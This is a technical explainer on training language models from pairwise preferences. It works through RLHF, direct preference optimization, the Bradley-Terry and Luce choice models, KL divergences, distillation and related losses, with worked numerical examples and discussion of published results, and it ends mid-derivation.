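# Preference-based fine-tuning of language models as maximum likelihood and as distillation

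## How language models are trained on pairwise preferences

Preference-based fine-tuning is one of the last stages in training a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and has usually been trained on a set of good example answers. Developers then collect comparisons in which an annotator, either a person or another model, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training on these choices makes responses like the preferred ones more probable relative to responses like the rejected ones. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, written π, because it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every response y to a prompt x. The *reference model*, π_ref, is the fixed model from which training starts.

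Developers use the records in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate network, the reward model, to give each response a numerical score that fits the annotators' choices. They then train the policy to generate responses that score well. Direct methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy's probabilities to fit the recorded choices in a single supervised step. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They claimed that one classification loss solves the same problem as the two-stage procedure.

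RLHF is the older of the two and was first used outside language modeling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of such feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the procedure to language models, with annotators choosing among four samples. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it for summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions. Annotators in the 2022 study preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

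Researchers dispute whether the two routes arrive at the same estimate. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that they end at the same policy under idealised conditions (exact optimisation, and policies and reward models that can express the same set of scores). A reward model cannot hold more information about the annotators than the records it was trained on, and sampling new responses from the policy adds none, so the two-stage route should at best match the direct one. In practice, however, the comparisons the paper reviews favour the two-stage route. Lambert, in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also reports that direct methods perform slightly worse, although developers of leading models still use them because they are simple.

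If the theorem holds but the results differ, some condition of the theorem must fail in practice. Where to look for the failure depends partly on how one interprets a direct method. One interpretation is maximum-likelihood estimation, in which the policy's own probabilities serve as a statistical model of how annotators choose, and training fits that model to their recorded choices. Another is distillation, in which the policy learns to reproduce the preferences of a reward model.

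### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). In one post from the data of Stiennon and colleagues, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first date, a trip to the beach. One model's summary mentions a girl he met a few days ago and includes his question about what to bring and do. Another model's summary adds that this is his first date ever, that they will cycle there, and that he is nervous. If an annotator picks the second summary, the record contains the post as x, the second summary as y_w and the first as y_l. It doesn't include the reason for the choice or how much better the winner was.

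Projects collect comparisons in different ways. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and the original posters, and released 64,832 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and, to save time, asked them to rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass. To fix this, they processed all the pairs for a prompt together. Christiano and colleagues also allowed ties, which they recorded as half a vote for each clip, and discarded pairs the annotator could not compare.

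Annotators often disagree about which response is better. The contractors who labelled Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the researchers on the summarisation project agreed 73% of the time. Any rule that always predicts the same winner for a given pair would fail to match many of these labels, so the usual models predict the probability that an annotator will choose each response.

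### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have long used to rank players or products from pairwise results. It gives each response a score r(x, y) and sets the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Take two responses with scores of 2.3 and 1.2. The gap is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that three annotators in four will choose the first response. A gap of zero gives 0.5 and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Put the other way round, the gap is the logarithm of the odds: odds of three to one correspond to ln 3, or roughly 1.1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of who will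 win.

The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 102.3 and 101.2 give the same prediction as 2.3 and 1.2, and adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by their annotators scored zero on average.

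The formula also implies that the error rate approaches zero as the gap between scores grows, but real annotators still make mistakes when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. With this correction, a gap of 1.1 gives a probability of about 0.73 instead of 0.75, and no gap gives more than 0.95. A larger worry is that one score per response has to account for everyone's choices. Swamy and colleagues make this assumption for most of their analysis but call it unreasonable for data pooled across annotators.

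### Maximum likelihood and the reward model

Maximum likelihood is a way to choose the parameters of a probability model by taking the values that make the observed data most probable. Suppose a coin lands heads 15 times in 20 tosses. If p is its chance of heads, the probability of that exact sequence is p¹⁵(1 − p)⁵. For a fair coin, this is about 0.00000095. At p = 0.75 it is about 0.000013, some 14 times higher. Every other value of p gives a lower probability, so 0.75 is the maximum-likelihood estimate. In practice, one takes the logarithm, 15 log p + 5 log(1 − p), because sums are easier to handle than products, and minimises its negative as the loss.

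Now let 20 annotators compare the same two responses, and let 15 of them choose the first. The arithmetic is the same. Since the Bradley-Terry model sets p = σ(gap), the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is the value at which σ equals 0.75, which is 1.1 again. Real datasets seldom have 20 votes on a pair, and many have one. A neural network with weights φ therefore has to compute the scores from the text, so that what it learns from one pair carries over to others. Its loss is the average over the dataset of

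−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)).

A pair adds −ln 0.75 ≈ 0.29 to the total if the network scores the preferred response 1.1 higher than the other, and −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39 if it scores the preferred response 1.1 lower. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average.

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. For example, if the score is a weighted sum of features, such as a response's length and its number of factual errors, then the score gap is the same weighted sum of the differences in those features, and the loss above is the ordinary logistic-regression loss on those differences. A reward model learns the features as well as the weights. Stiennon and colleagues started with their supervised summarisation model and added a linear layer that outputs a single number. A reward model can predict an annotator's choices about as well as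 a fellow annotator can. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models matched 72.4% of the choices made by annotators who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% of those made by annotators who had not.

A direct method keeps this loss but computes the score r from the probabilities that the policy assigns to the two responses, so fitting the classifier also trains the policy.

### Two directions of the KL divergence

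The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q over responses,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and it generally changes when p and q trade places. With a target distribution and a policy, KL(target ‖ policy) is the *forward* KL and KL(policy ‖ target) is the *reverse* KL. Invented figures for a prompt with three possible responses show how much the direction can matter (natural logarithms throughout):

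| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Narrow policy | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Even policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The forward KL weights each response by how often the target produces it, so it heavily penalizes the narrow policy for almost never producing response B, which makes up half of the target's output. The reverse KL weights each response by how often the *policy* produces it, so it penalizes the even policy for producing C a third of the time when the target almost never does. The even policy is therefore the better fit under the forward KL, and the narrow policy is the better fit under the reverse KL.

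Maximum likelihood training minimises the forward KL divergence, from the data to the model. This divergence equals the model's average loss minus the entropy of the data, and the entropy does not depend on the model, so minimising the loss also minimises the divergence. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) write reward-model training in this form, as minimising the KL divergence from the annotator's choice probabilities to the reward model's predictions. These distributions are over the two possible outcomes of a comparison, so fitting them closely is not the same as closely fitting a distribution over whole responses.

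### Distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress large networks. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, observe that a trained classifier's output contains more information than its top answer. The training label for a photograph of a BMW is only "BMW". A large trained network also assigns small probabilities to the wrong answers, and it gives "garbage truck" a probability many times higher than "carrot". Those ratios contain information about how the large network generalises. Later papers, such as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), call the large network the *teacher* and the small one the *student*. The student learns to match all the teacher's probabilities, or soft targets, often supplemented by the true (hard) labels.

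On a test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors. A small network made 146 when trained on hard labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In another run, they removed every 3 from the small network's training data. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they raised a single bias term, which they tuned on the test results. The small network had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

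Hinton and colleagues soften the targets by dividing the network's raw scores by a number above one, the *temperature*, before converting them to probabilities. They show that at high temperatures, matching the probabilities amounts to minimising the squared difference between the teacher's and the student's scores, if each set of scores averages zero.

Both forms of distillation, matching a teacher's probabilities and matching its scores, carry over to preferences. A hard label records that the annotator chose response A. A reward model can supply a soft label, such as a 0.75 probability that A wins, even for pairs that nobody has labelled. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) match scores in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They use a squared-error loss to train the policy so that the reward differences implied by its probabilities match those of an explicit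 reward model. The teacher and student can be the same size, since the goal is no longer compression.

### The RLHF objective

In RLHF the reward model has a different job, which is to grade whatever the policy writes. The first stage is the logistic regression above. The second stage looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where E is the average over prompts x and over responses y that the policy itself generates. The objective is expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the price.

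In each round of the second stage, the policy receives a prompt and writes a response, and the reward model scores it. The training program subtracts β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] from the score, then adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with a good net score become more probable. If the policy has made a response four times as probable as the reference model did, the log-ratio is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The penalty is then 0.14 points of reward at β = 0.1 and 1.39 points at β = 1, so a larger β requires a larger gain in reward to justify the same shift in probability. Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers can't differentiate the objective directly through the sampling step, so they have relied on reinforcement-learning algorithms, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO). This training is *online* because the responses come from the policy as it changes, whereas DPO in its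 basic form is *offline* because it uses a fixed set of pairs.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. To test the effect of weakening the KL term, they trained policies at a range of values of β and asked annotators to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, annotators' preference for them fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with human judgement.

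The KL term runs from the policy to the reference model, so it is a reverse KL. Swamy and colleagues show that the whole second stage also minimises a reverse KL, from the policy to a distribution that the reward model defines. They describe RLHF as fitting first a reward model by forward KL and then a policy by reverse KL, whereas a direct method fits the policy by forward KL alone. The second fit takes a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model, and much of DPO's appeal was the prospect of avoiding the sampling loop.

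## Direct preference optimization as maximum likelihood

DPO avoids the sampling loop because the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward function, a short formula known from earlier research on reinforcement learning gives the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to express the reward function in terms of its optimal policy. They used this expression in place of a reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry model, and fitted the policy to the annotators' choices by maximum likelihood.

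### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The denominator is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products are positive but generally don't sum to one. Dividing each by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), gives a proper distribution,

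π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy affects only the second term, which is zero when π equals π* and lowers the total otherwise, so the best policy is π* itself.

Invented figures for a prompt with three possible responses show the reweighting at β = 1:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
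| Reward | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Optimal policy | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Log-ratio of optimal policy to reference | −1.16 | −0.06 | 1.03 |

The products in the third row add up to Z = 3.20. Response C starts as the least likely of the three and ends with more than half the probability. At β = 0.5, the same rewards would raise its probability to about 84%.

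To run the formula in reverse, one takes logarithms and solves for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term is the *implicit reward*, which the last row of the table shows. Each entry there is 1.16 lower than the original reward, and 1.16 is log Z. For a real prompt nobody can compute Z(x) exactly, because the sum covers every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens alone. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels:

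P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)]).

In the table, C beats B with probability σ(1.10) ≈ 0.75 whether one uses the original rewards or the log-ratios. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice gives the DPO loss, the average over the dataset of

−log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]).

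This is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference model. Each is a sum over the response's tokens. The reference values never change, so they can be computed in advance. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook, that doing so halves peak memory use.

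The value of β determines how far the policy must move to represent a given preference. At β = 0.1, odds of three to one require a difference of about 11 between the two log-ratios, so the policy must change the two responses' relative probability by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The change per token is much smaller, because a response's probability is a product over many tokens. If the whole shift fell on one 100-token response, each token's probability would change by about 12% on average.

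### What one update does

Write r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward under the current policy. The gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's weights θ is

−β E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x))].

Training moves the weights against this gradient, which pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor in front, σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), scales this update. It is the probability that the current policy, read as a Bradley-Terry model, assigns to the rejected response being preferred. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5 and a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. When the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, the weight is about 0.05. When it is 3 lower, the weight is about 0.95. Pairs that the policy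 already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore contribute little to the gradient, and training concentrates on the rest.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler loss, which raised log π_θ(y_w | x) and lowered log π_θ(y_l | x) without the weight. On the summarisation task, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times in a row. They attribute the repetition to the simpler loss not limiting how strongly training lowers the probability of rejected responses.

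A training step tends to raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one, but it may not do both, because both gradients act on the same network. Two responses to the same prompt usually share many words, so a step that lowers the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the preferred one.

### Rewards that differ only by prompt

Rafailov and colleagues prove that replacing the reward function with a log-ratio does not restrict the rewards that the method can learn, up to equivalence, if the policy can represent any distribution over responses. They call two reward functions r and r′ equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Under the Bradley-Terry model, equivalent rewards predict the same choices. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) multiplies π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x,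 y)/β) by the same factor for every response, and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor.

Preference pairs can therefore identify only the class, but that is enough to determine the policy. Each class contains exactly one log-ratio, the member for which Z(x) = 1 (the last row of the table). The proof requires β > 0 and a reference model that gives every response nonzero probability. A response with zero reference probability would also have zero probability under π*, no matter how high its reward.

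Implicit rewards are therefore not comparable between prompts. The subtracted β log Z(x) differs from prompt to prompt, so a response to one question with an implicit reward of 2 may have a lower original reward than a response to another question with an implicit reward of 1.

### A likelihood of labels

Rafailov and colleagues call their loss a maximum likelihood objective for the policy. DPO takes both responses as given and maximises the probability of the annotator's preference label. Maximum likelihood training of a language model usually means maximising the probability that the model would write the training texts, as supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses does by minimising −log π_θ(y_w | x).

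Training can raise the modelled probability of the preference label while lowering the probability of the preferred response. Suppose that the reference model gives each response in a pair a probability of 0.2, and that training takes the preferred one to 0.1 and the rejected one to 0.01. With β = 1, the modelled probability of the label rises from 0.5 to 0.91, while the probability of the preferred response halves. Because probabilities sum to one, the 0.29 that the pair loses goes to responses outside the data, which no annotator has compared, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out. The loss has no term to prevent this. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) writes DPO and several related losses as functions of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, and both probabilities can fall while that ratio rises.

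This happens in practice. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs of dialogue responses for 1,000 passes. Between the first pass and the last, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the preferred responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones. The typical preferred response became about 10²⁶ times less likely, even though its average log-probability advantage over the rejected response grew from 11.7 to 128.6. This is an extreme setting, with a small, old model and very many passes, but Lambert describes the same joint decline as a core issue with DPO and adds that its practical impact is not well known.

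Some decline in the likelihood of preferred responses is to be expected. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument based on the average of log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over responses sampled from the reference model. This average equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is never positive, so any policy that differs from the reference model must on average assign lower log-probability to that model's own responses. Preferred responses often resemble these samples, for example when the reference model has been fine-tuned on them, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend when no suitable starting model exists. *MaPPO* calls the decline inevitable, which goes too far because the identity covers only samples from the reference model, and preferred responses written by another model or a person need not behave like them.

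A second symptom is that the trained policy can still give the worse response a higher probability. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on pairs scored by GPT-4 and tested it on held-out pairs. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward was higher for the preferred response in 71.8% of pairs, but the policy's own probability was higher in only 49.5%, up from 43.5% before training. The loss depends on changes in probability relative to the reference model, so a policy can predict the labels well and still be more likely to write the worse response if the reference model favoured that response strongly enough. Lowering β to 0.005 raised the share of pairs in which the policy gave the preferred response a higher probability to 70.4%, because a smaller β requires larger shifts in probability to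 fit the labels. But the model's score on a test of instruction-following fell from 16.25 at β = 0.01 to 12.36 at β = 0.005.

None of this makes the likelihood of texts the better objective. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone brought no significant improvement over the starting model. This method ignores the rejected summary in each pair, so the model cannot learn what was wrong with it.

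### Where the pairs come from

The probability of a record factors into parts for the prompt, the two responses and the label. In the form that *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) sets out, with q for the model that wrote the responses and c for the label, it is

P(x) · q(y₁ | x) · q(y₂ | x) · P(c | x, y₁, y₂).

Only the last factor depends on the policy π_θ, so the others are constants during training. The likelihood therefore has the same form whether the responses came from the reference model, a competitor's model or a person. Likewise, in any regression, an experimenter may choose the inputs freely and model only the outcome.

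Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They argue that estimating π* is a density-estimation problem and that DPO is not strictly maximum likelihood unless the pairs come from π*. That would be correct if DPO fitted the texts of the responses, but it fits the preference labels. For a likelihood of labels, it is enough that the formula for the choice probability does not depend on how the pairs arose, which they also observe. Their own method uses a reward model to select responses that approximate samples from π* and then to label them. It beat DPO with both human and automated judges, but the extra labels and pairs closer to samples from π* could explain that result even though ordinary DPO is also a maximum-likelihood estimator.

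The factorisation fails if the selection of pairs depends on the label. For example, if a team discards every pair in which the annotator disagreed with an existing reward model, the remaining labels look more consistent than the annotators are, and the fit exaggerates the reward gaps between responses.

The source of the pairs determines which comparisons the policy fits well, even though it does not appear in the formula. The loss is an average over the pairs in the dataset, so it depends mostly on common kinds of comparison and not at all on absent ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that when no pair includes a good response, the data may not identify its reward, and the loss provides no signal to make it more likely. Any increase in its probability then comes from how the network generalises.

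Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that with unlimited labels from Bradley-Terry annotators, minimising the DPO loss minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences from the true choice probabilities to the policy's predictions. The sum has one term for each pair of responses, weighted by the number of times the pair occurs in the data. If the policy can match every choice probability, the best fit does so whatever the weights are. Otherwise, the weights determine how the best fit trades off errors on different pairs.

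Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and assigns the responses probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can't make the first more likely without making the second less likely. It starts at θ = 0, with all three equally likely. Suppose that almost every comparison is between the first response and the third. The first is better, so the best fit has a positive θ, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. With β = 10, that probability falls from 0.33 to 0.30, and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.97. If almost every comparison is instead between the first and the second, the best fit has a negative θ and the average reward rises. Both fits are exact maximum-likelihood estimates from unlimited data.

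### When the estimate is the RLHF policy

A loss can be a valid likelihood without leading to the policy that RLHF aims for. The DPO likelihood is maximized at π* only if four conditions hold.

The DPO likelihood is correct only if annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model for some reward function. If they follow another rule, the DPO estimate is only the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to their behaviour on the pairs in the data.

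The set of policies that the network can represent must also contain π*. Rafailov and colleagues derive π* for a policy that can assign any probability to any response. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so Gopalan and colleagues expect this condition to fail in most cases. The two papers are consistent, because every class of rewards corresponds to some policy, but a given network may be unable to represent that policy. How much this harms a large model has to be measured experimentally and can't be inferred from a one-parameter example.

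Training must then reach the maximum of the likelihood, which developers seldom try to do. For example, Liu, Liu and Cohan picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, which guards against overfitting but does not give the maximum-likelihood estimate for the training data. In the GPT-2 experiment, the gap between preferred and rejected responses was 54.0 after 100 passes and 128.6 after 1,000, so the result depended on when training stopped. With one label per pair, the likelihood may have no finite maximum.

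Finally, the labels must be independent given the pairs, because the likelihood multiplies their probabilities. Labels that one person supplies in one sitting may all reflect that person's habits. Labels for pairs taken from a single ranking are dependent, because if C ranks above B and B above A, then C must also rank above A.

If all four conditions hold and the data cover the relevant responses, the estimate approaches π* as the number of labels grows. The theorems that equate DPO with RLHF depend on assumptions like these.

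### Rankings, margins and other losses

*DPO Unchained* (2025) divides DPO into three parts that can be changed separately: the formula that turns a policy into a reward, the model that turns rewards into choice probabilities, and the logarithmic loss on those probabilities. Changing the choice model gives a different likelihood, while replacing the logarithmic loss generally means the method is no longer maximum likelihood.

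For rankings, the usual choice model is the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If s_k is the score of the response in k-th place, the probability of the ranking is

Π_k [exp s_k / Σ_{j≥k} exp s_j].

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the implicit reward for s_k, and the unknown β log Z(x) again cancels because each factor compares responses to the same prompt. The product of these factors is a true likelihood, and its negative logarithm is a DPO loss for whole rankings. Lambert reports that developers use this loss far less than the pairwise version.

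With the rewards from the table, the exponentials of the scores for C, B and A are in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1. The ranking C, B, A has probability 9/13 × 3/4 ≈ 0.52. Treating the ranking as three independent pairs gives 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.90 ≈ 0.51. The two figures are close, but the pairwise calculation also assigns about 11% of the probability to circular outcomes, such as C over B, B over A and A over C, which no ranking can produce.

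An annotator may compare some responses and not others, which gives a partial order. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) handles this case by summing the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all complete rankings that agree with the known comparisons. The resulting loss reduces to the ordinary DPO loss for a single comparison and to the version above for a full ranking.

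SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) looks similar to DPO and appeared slightly earlier, but it has a different basis. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, minimise

max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w | x) + log π_θ(y_l | x)) − λ log π_θ(y_ref | x).

The first term is a hinge loss. It falls linearly as the preferred response's log-probability rises relative to the rejected one's, and is zero once the difference reaches the margin δ. It uses the policy's own probabilities, with no reference model. The second term, with weight λ, is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on a target text y_ref, and it keeps the policy near its starting point. SLiC-HF therefore includes a likelihood of texts, but not a likelihood of preferences.

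The hinge term isn't a likelihood of labels. If a loss is the negative logarithm of a choice probability, then the values of e^(−loss) for "the first response wins" and "the second wins" must add up to one. The logistic loss meets this condition, since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 for every gap z. For the hinge with δ = 1, the sum is 0.74 when the two log-probabilities are equal and 1.14 when they differ by 1.

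The two losses also lead to different fitted gaps. The logistic loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.1 if 75% of annotators prefer one response, and at about 2.9 if 95% do. The hinge loss is lowest at the margin, δ, in both cases, so the fitted gap shows which response the majority prefers but not how large the majority is. For this reason Liu, Zhao and colleagues liken DPO to logistic regression and SLiC-HF to a support vector machine, which fits a wide-margin boundary without estimating probabilities.

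SLiC-HF worked without a choice model. Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model directly on the Reddit comparisons and measured how often a separate ranking model preferred its summaries to human-written ones. The rate rose from 45% to 83%, whereas further fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone reached only 52%. Length may explain part of the difference, since the SLiC-HF summaries averaged 41 words, compared with 31 for the fine-tuned model, and grew longer as training continued.

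*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places DPO, IPO (a squared-error alternative) and a version of SLiC in a single family, in which each method applies a different convex function to the gap between log-ratios. Not every loss in this family corresponds to a likelihood. *Cal-DPO* (2024) suggests that SLiC and IPO may have an advantage because they do not assume Bradley-Terry choices and so can work with more general preferences. Without that assumption, however, the fitted gap can no longer be read as the log-odds of an annotator's choice.

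## What each method assumes about how an annotator chooses

The Bradley-Terry model turns a pair of scores into a choice probability but doesn't specify where an annotator's scores come from. In RLHF, they are rewards. Dumoulin and colleagues instead assume that each annotator has an *implicit preference distribution*, p*, over possible responses, and that a response's probability under p* determines its score. Learning from preferences then becomes density estimation, which means recovering a distribution from data. Two methods can fit the same labels equally well and still produce different policies, because they assume different links between p* and the annotator's choices.

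### The Luce choice rule

The simplest link is the Luce choice rule, which comes from mathematical psychology. Leaving out the prompt, it sets

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = p*(y₁) / [p*(y₁) + p*(y₂)].

If one response is three times as probable as another under p*, the annotator prefers it three times out of four. Setting r(y) = log p*(y) turns this rule into the Bradley-Terry formula. Psychologists have used the rule to infer the distribution a person has in mind. In a procedure by Sanborn and Griffiths, cited by Dumoulin and colleagues, people repeatedly choose between a current item and a proposed replacement. If their choices follow the rule, the chosen items eventually form a sample from p*.

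Theorem 1 in the paper concerns a reward model trained on such choices. Suppose that the annotator follows the Luce rule and that every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data. The expected loss then reaches its minimum when exp r_φ(y) is proportional to p*(y), or equivalently when

r_φ(y) = log p*(y) + C

for some constant C. The proof is short. The loss is lowest when the reward model predicts the annotator's choice probability correctly for every pair. Equal probabilities require equal gaps between scores, so r_φ(y) − log p*(y) must have the same value for every response.

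To illustrate the theorem, Dumoulin and colleagues simulated an annotator who compares numbers between −10 and 10. The annotator's p* had a narrow peak at −2.5 with 40% of the probability and a wider one at 2.5 with the other 60%. A small network trained as a reward model on 32,768 comparisons recovered both peaks. That is a lot of data for a one-dimensional problem, and no preference dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

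The Luce rule adds almost no restriction on the labels beyond Bradley-Terry. Any Bradley-Terry reward gives a Luce rule that predicts the same choices, with p*(y) = exp r(y) / Σ exp r(y′), as long as the sum is finite. The Luce rule also adds a candidate for the policy, p* itself. Since a language model is a normalised distribution, log π_θ(y) can replace the reward in the same loss. The constant C must then be zero, because both distributions sum to one, and the minimum is at π_θ = p*. Inclusive Learning from Human Feedback makes this substitution.

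Even if annotators follow the Luce rule, the p* it recovers may not be a good policy. Someone who picks curry over soup three times in four may not want curry for three meals in four. Dumoulin and colleagues say it is not obvious that annotators follow the rule exactly, or that p* is a good policy. Like every Bradley-Terry model, the rule also assumes that all annotators share one set of scores.

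### Preference behavior distribution equations

Dumoulin and colleagues extend the result to a family of choice models in which a response's score is a linear function of its log-probability:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(Ω(y₁) − Ω(y₂)), with Ω(y) = f(y) log p*(y) + g(y) and f(y) > 0.

They call Ω a *preference behavior distribution equation*. The factor f controls how strongly a response's probability affects the choice, and g adds a bonus or penalty that does not depend on p*. Both can vary between responses. The Luce rule is the case f = 1 and g = 0.

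Theorem 2 covers the case in which the annotator and the policy share an equation. If the loss predicts choices with the same f and g as the annotator uses, but with π_θ in place of p*, then its global minimum is at π_θ = p*. As before, a perfect fit makes the two sets of scores equal up to a constant C. The g terms cancel, which leaves

log p*(y) − log π_θ(y) = C/f(y).

If C were positive, every response would be more probable under p* than under π_θ, which is impossible because both distributions sum to one. C cannot be negative for the same reason, so C is zero and the two distributions are equal.

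DPO belongs to this family, with f = β and g(y) = −β log π_ref(y), so it can be interpreted in two ways. In the first, annotators choose by the same equation, their choices depend on how much more probable a response is under p* than under the reference model, and DPO recovers p*. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that this could happen if annotators judge only relative improvements, after allowing for the fluency that all the responses share. This is hard to believe as a general account, because annotators do not see the reference model's probabilities, and developers reuse one set of labels to fine-tune many models. Each new reference model would imply a new p*, even though the annotators and their labels had not changed.

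The more natural assumption is that annotators follow the plain Luce rule and the developer minimises the DPO loss anyway. The scores then match when β log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] = log p*(y) + C, so the optimum is

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p*(y)^(1/β).

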